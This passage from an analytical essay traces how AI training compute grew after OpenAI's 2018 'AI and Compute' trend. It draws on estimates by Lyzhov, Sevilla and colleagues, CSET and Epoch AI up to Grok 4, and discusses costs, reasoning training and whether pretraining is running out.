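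Evidence from this period gives weaker support to the claim that safety research needs the largest models. Stiennon and colleagues needed models that could write a decent summary, but their main result came from one with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. This result supports working with capable models without showing that researchers had to build the most capable one. The claim is more persuasive for dangers that small models cannot display, such as skilled deception, but in 2020 it was mostly a prediction.

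Anthropic showed some restraint at first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for research and did not release it to the public until the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic also said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found the company's reasoning unpersuasive because it left out the strong incentives that founders, funders and employees would have to accelerate. *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, and that the company later released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier.

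## Compute growth and scaling after 2020

Growth in training compute slowed much sooner than Carey and Bergal had expected. They thought it would slow when companies could no longer afford it. In early 2021, Lyzhov (2021) added newer systems to OpenAI's chart in a LessWrong post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. He found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years.

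### The stall after AlphaGo Zero

Lyzhov mostly estimated compute from chip time, as OpenAI had done when papers gave few details, and readers checked his estimates. One reader cited an earlier calculation that gave AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 15 times AlphaGo Zero's compute and enough to roughly continue the trend. The calculation assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days on 16 TPUs each. Lyzhov replied that the 600 were successive versions, and that DeepMind's later paper described 12 agents training for 44 days on 32 TPUs each, from which he calculated 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

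Another reader then noticed that he had confused single chips with the boards that hold them. Correcting this lowered the estimate for AlphaStar to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which strengthens Lyzhov's case. But the estimates for AlphaStar differed by a factor of 40 even though DeepMind had published a detailed paper about it, so estimates for systems with no published details deserve little trust.

Lyzhov calculated that returning to the trend would take about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The multiple depends on where the trend line starts. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero onwards, the largest run of April 2021 would have used about 2,700 times as much as GPT-3. Lyzhov's figure is much lower, evidently because AlphaGo Zero lay well above a line through the middle of OpenAI's points.

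### 123 systems instead of 15

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have experimental results and improve on earlier systems. It also had to be notable, for example because more than 1,000 papers cited it. They relied more on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards. They left out a few systems that used unusually little compute for their time, such as some poker programs.

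They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute. To allow for errors in the estimates, they repeated each fit 1,000 times on random resamples of the data, multiplying each system's compute by a random factor between 1/2 and 2. They divided the history into three eras:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | All except very large runs | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
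| September 2015 to 2022 | Very large runs | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The very large runs began with AlphaGo and used about 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them out by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that gave the same selection. This method is somewhat circular, and they said they were not confident in the distinction. Still, other thresholds gave similar doubling times, from 10.3 to 11.6 months for the very large runs.

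They also investigated why OpenAI had found 3.4 months. The table gives their doubling times in months, split at the publication of AlphaZero in December 2017:

| Period | All systems | Very large runs | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 3.0 (from September 2015) | 4.5 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| Whole period | 5.7 | 10.7 (from September 2015) | 5.7 |

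The doubling time was 3.7 months across 31 systems from nearly the same years as OpenAI's chart. OpenAI's small sample therefore made little difference, and its result depended mainly on the years it covered. Those years ended with a group of very large training runs, mostly for game-playing programs, which made the trend steeper. Without those runs, the doubling time for 2012 to 2017 is 4.5 months.

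Compute appears to grow faster in each half than over the whole period because the fitted line drops where the halves meet, from about 10^21 FLOP to 5 × 10^19. The very large runs account for much of the drop, but the line for the other systems also falls about fivefold. Some of the apparent speed within each half is therefore probably noise from fitting scattered points over a few years. The 95% range for the 3.7-month estimate was 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.7 months for the whole period.

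Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed after 2017 or the very large runs had split off onto their own trend. They preferred the second explanation because it fitted the later data better and because a few companies had suddenly become willing to pay far more for a single run.

AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master also affect the trend among record-setting runs. With both programs included, the paper's text gives a doubling time of one year for records from 2016 to 2022, while its table gives 8.5 months. Without them, the table gives 7.5 months and the points lie much closer to a line. Because these outliers come early in the period, they make later growth look slower, although they made growth up to 2017 look faster.

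The paper's cost figures suggest that the stall occurred partly because companies were unwilling to spend more. The paper cites estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The largest projects were getting cheaper, so companies had not yet reached the limit of what they could spend. The paper's other possible explanations are a chip shortage from 2020, the difficulty of splitting one model across many processors, and large runs that companies kept secret.

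### A projection that passed US GDP

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked how long the 3.4-month trend could last. Their report reused OpenAI's title, *AI and Compute*. They took the price of Google's TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day at full speed, and multiplied it by the compute that the trend predicted:

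| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | |

Cheaper computing would barely delay the point at which a training run on the trend cost more than US GDP. That point would come in November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser also estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By December 2025, a single run on the trend would need all of those chips for three years. If the actual supply were ten times their estimate, that would happen only a year later.

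This argument is the same as Carey's but uses newer prices, and it was right about the trend. Lohn and Musser noted that when GPT-3 appeared, the trend implied that the largest training run would use 20,000 petaflop/s-days, over five times what GPT-3 used. They also noted that the slowdown might already have begun.

Their advice has held up less well. They expected future progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute, and recommended that governments invest in talent instead of simply trying to outspend rivals. A later CSET paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, still described demand for the largest models as apparently slowing. Training compute could not sustain its earlier exponential trend, but it kept growing at a slower rate for years.

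### From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of 4-fold to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. In September 2026, Epoch still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

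AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017, 93 months earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months:

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 3 × 10^31 FLOP

Grok 4 used about 55,000 times less than that, a shortfall of nearly five orders of magnitude. The actual increase was about 3,100-fold, or 11.6 doublings, which gives:

93 / 11.6 ≈ 8 months per doubling

If the Grok 4 estimate were ten times too low, the doubling time would be 6.2 months, and if it were ten times too high, 11.2 months. In either case, compute would have grown more slowly than the 2018 trend predicted. The lower line that Lohn and Musser drew predicts about 5 × 10^29 FLOP for July 2025, which is still about 1,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

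The average doubling time of eight months combines a period of slow growth with a period of much faster growth. Training compute roughly doubled in the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, then grew about 1,600-fold in the 62 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, doubling every 5.8 months.

The growth looks much steadier when measured from AlexNet in 2012. Grok 4 used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet, which is 30 doublings in 154 months, or one every 5.1 months. At that rate, a record run in October 2017 would have used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and AlphaGo Zero used about 90 times that. OpenAI's chart happened to end on one of the most extreme outliers in the field's history. Amodei and Hernandez could not have known this in 2018, but a forecast that started from AlphaGo Zero treated an exceptional project as typical.

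Brockman's June 2018 forecast of five more years of growth implied about 145,000 times the compute. OpenAI released GPT-4 within that period. Epoch AI says GPT-4 took a similar amount of compute to Claude 3 Opus, which it estimates at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the increase since AlphaGo Zero was closer to 100-fold. Gwern's slower scenario, with 5-fold growth a year, was much closer. It implied a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute in late 2024, and Grok 4 passed that level in July 2025.

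No research group appears to have published a training-compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Some forum writers guess that the largest used a little over 10^27 FLOP, based on the chips they think the companies have. Even if these guesses are far off, the models would still be well below OpenAI's trend, which extrapolates to about 6 × 10^32 FLOP by October 2026.

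Grok 4's training compute, 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, also came close to one of Carey's brain-based targets, the 6.6 million he calculated for simulating a brain for 18 years at the median estimate. On OpenAI's trend, compute would have reached this level about three and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, but it took nearly eight. This much compute did not produce a system that could learn as people do, since no frontier system scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 the following March. Either the median estimate is too low or the algorithms of 2025 learned much less efficiently than a brain.

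### What one run costs and what a company spends

The 2018 trend stopped holding while the largest runs still cost millions of dollars, far below Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a company, and single runs have remained well below it since.

Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison 2025). Renting the compute to train AlphaGo Zero would have cost about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

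Nobody has disclosed what Grok 4 cost to train, but Lohn and Musser's price gives a rough upper estimate. At $450 per petaflop/s-day, its compute would have cost $2.6 billion. Chips rarely run at full speed, and Lohn and Musser thought their method understated GPT-3's cost by a factor of nearly three. A fairer figure at 2021 prices may therefore be $7 billion, though newer chips would have lowered the cost.

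Training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in early 2023 would become a $20 billion run in about 2027:

ln(200) / ln(3.5) ≈ 4.2 years

Company-wide spending is already much larger, but it pays for more than one run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This covers failed experiments, small test models and answering customers' questions as well as training. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year. That is nearly five times the $200 billion that Carey thought a government might spend on one experiment, but it buys chips and buildings that many companies will use for years.

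Carey therefore underestimated how much money AI could attract, but not how much anyone would spend on a single experiment. Companies have spread the money over many runs.

### How long 5-fold growth can last

The compute of new AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute. The largest runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while by lasting longer or using a bigger share of the chips, but neither run length nor chip share can grow indefinitely.

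Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this. It argues that a run of more than about nine months rarely makes sense economically, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms and still finish at about the same time. On current trends, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029.

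Yafah Edelman, who runs Epoch's data team, predicted in a 2025 conversation published by Epoch AI that growth would slow from 5-fold to between 2.5-fold and 3-fold a year within about two years, or perhaps a year later because finished models take time to reach the public. Companies also want to release products quickly, and a model still needs a lot of work after its initial training. Her colleague Jaime Sevilla, first author of the 2022 study, objected that companies were building giant data centres to train giant models. She agreed that they could keep up the pace for a couple of years if they used whole data centres for single training runs, but did not expect them to. Both thought 10^29 FLOP was plausible by the end of the decade. Reaching that from Grok 4 would take growth of about 2.6-fold a year.

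The leading laboratories can still increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows because other companies use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects the laboratories' growth to depend more directly on chip production once they have taken a much larger share. Keeping up the current pace would then require an economic expansion far beyond today's spending.

### Better algorithms and the turn to reasoning

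More compute was only part of why models improved. In the Epoch data that John Crox used, effective compute grew 10.7-fold per year, and more compute accounts for a little over half of that growth, measured in doublings.

The 10.7-fold rate is close to the 11.5-fold growth OpenAI had reported for compute alone. A forecaster who extended the 2018 trend and assumed no progress in algorithms would have predicted roughly the right growth in effective compute, but only because overestimating the growth in compute offset the error of ignoring algorithmic progress.

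These figures mainly describe pretraining. From 2024, laboratories put much more effort into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. This taught models to write long chains of reasoning before answering.

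Pretraining still matters because the model must sometimes succeed before it has anything to learn from. A few thousand attempts provide several good examples if the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, but probably none if it succeeds once in a million.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that had additional reasoning training. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Because the reasoning training took little extra compute, Epoch thinks it probably improved the leading models more per FLOP than further pretraining would have. However, o1 also uses more compute to answer each question, and the comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of the training.

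That additional compute at run time does not appear in a count of training compute. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model of GPT-3's size that writes 10,000 tokens uses:

2 × 175 × 10^9 × 10,000 = 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP

An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 100 times as much compute as one of 100 tokens, but training GPT-3 took as much compute as 90 million of these long answers. A company can therefore use far more compute on a hard question and still use very little compared with training. If it does so for millions of users every day, the total soon matches the compute used in a training run.

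Progress sped up after this change. According to Epoch AI, the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute did not grow correspondingly faster. This is good evidence that reasoning training and longer answers contributed a lot, although companies were also improving their data and other methods.

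### Whether pretraining is running out

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, made many people doubt that larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found the model disappointing. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer he believed OpenAI had considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

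Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the last. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training. Scaling post-training further would have taken more time and compute, and Epoch thinks that competition made the company unwilling to wait.

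This estimate covers only the final run. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than it did for GPT-4.5, because its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez chose the compute of the final run as the best guide to how powerful a model is, but by GPT-5 it had become a poorer guide.

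GPT-4.5's reception is also weak evidence that the scaling laws failed. Those laws predict loss, and a tenfold increase in compute lowers it by only about 10%. A model can match the predicted loss and still disappoint people who compare it with a smaller model trained to reason. Defenders of pretraining add that GPT-4.5 used only about ten times GPT-4's compute, so people should have expected a smaller improvement than in earlier generations. Sceptics can reply that a tenfold increase is expensive, and if customers hardly notice the result, companies have a good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

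The argument continued in 2026, when some forum writers took Anthropic's Claude Mythos as proof that much larger pretraining runs still bring worthwhile gains. But outsiders have no reliable figures for its size or training compute, so they cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale up the later stages of training, but there is no public figure to check that prediction against.

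METR's recent analysis of Anthropic's models suggests another source of progress. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimates that the models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI systems that help researchers. Running those systems takes a great deal of compute, which is not counted in the training compute of the model they help to build.
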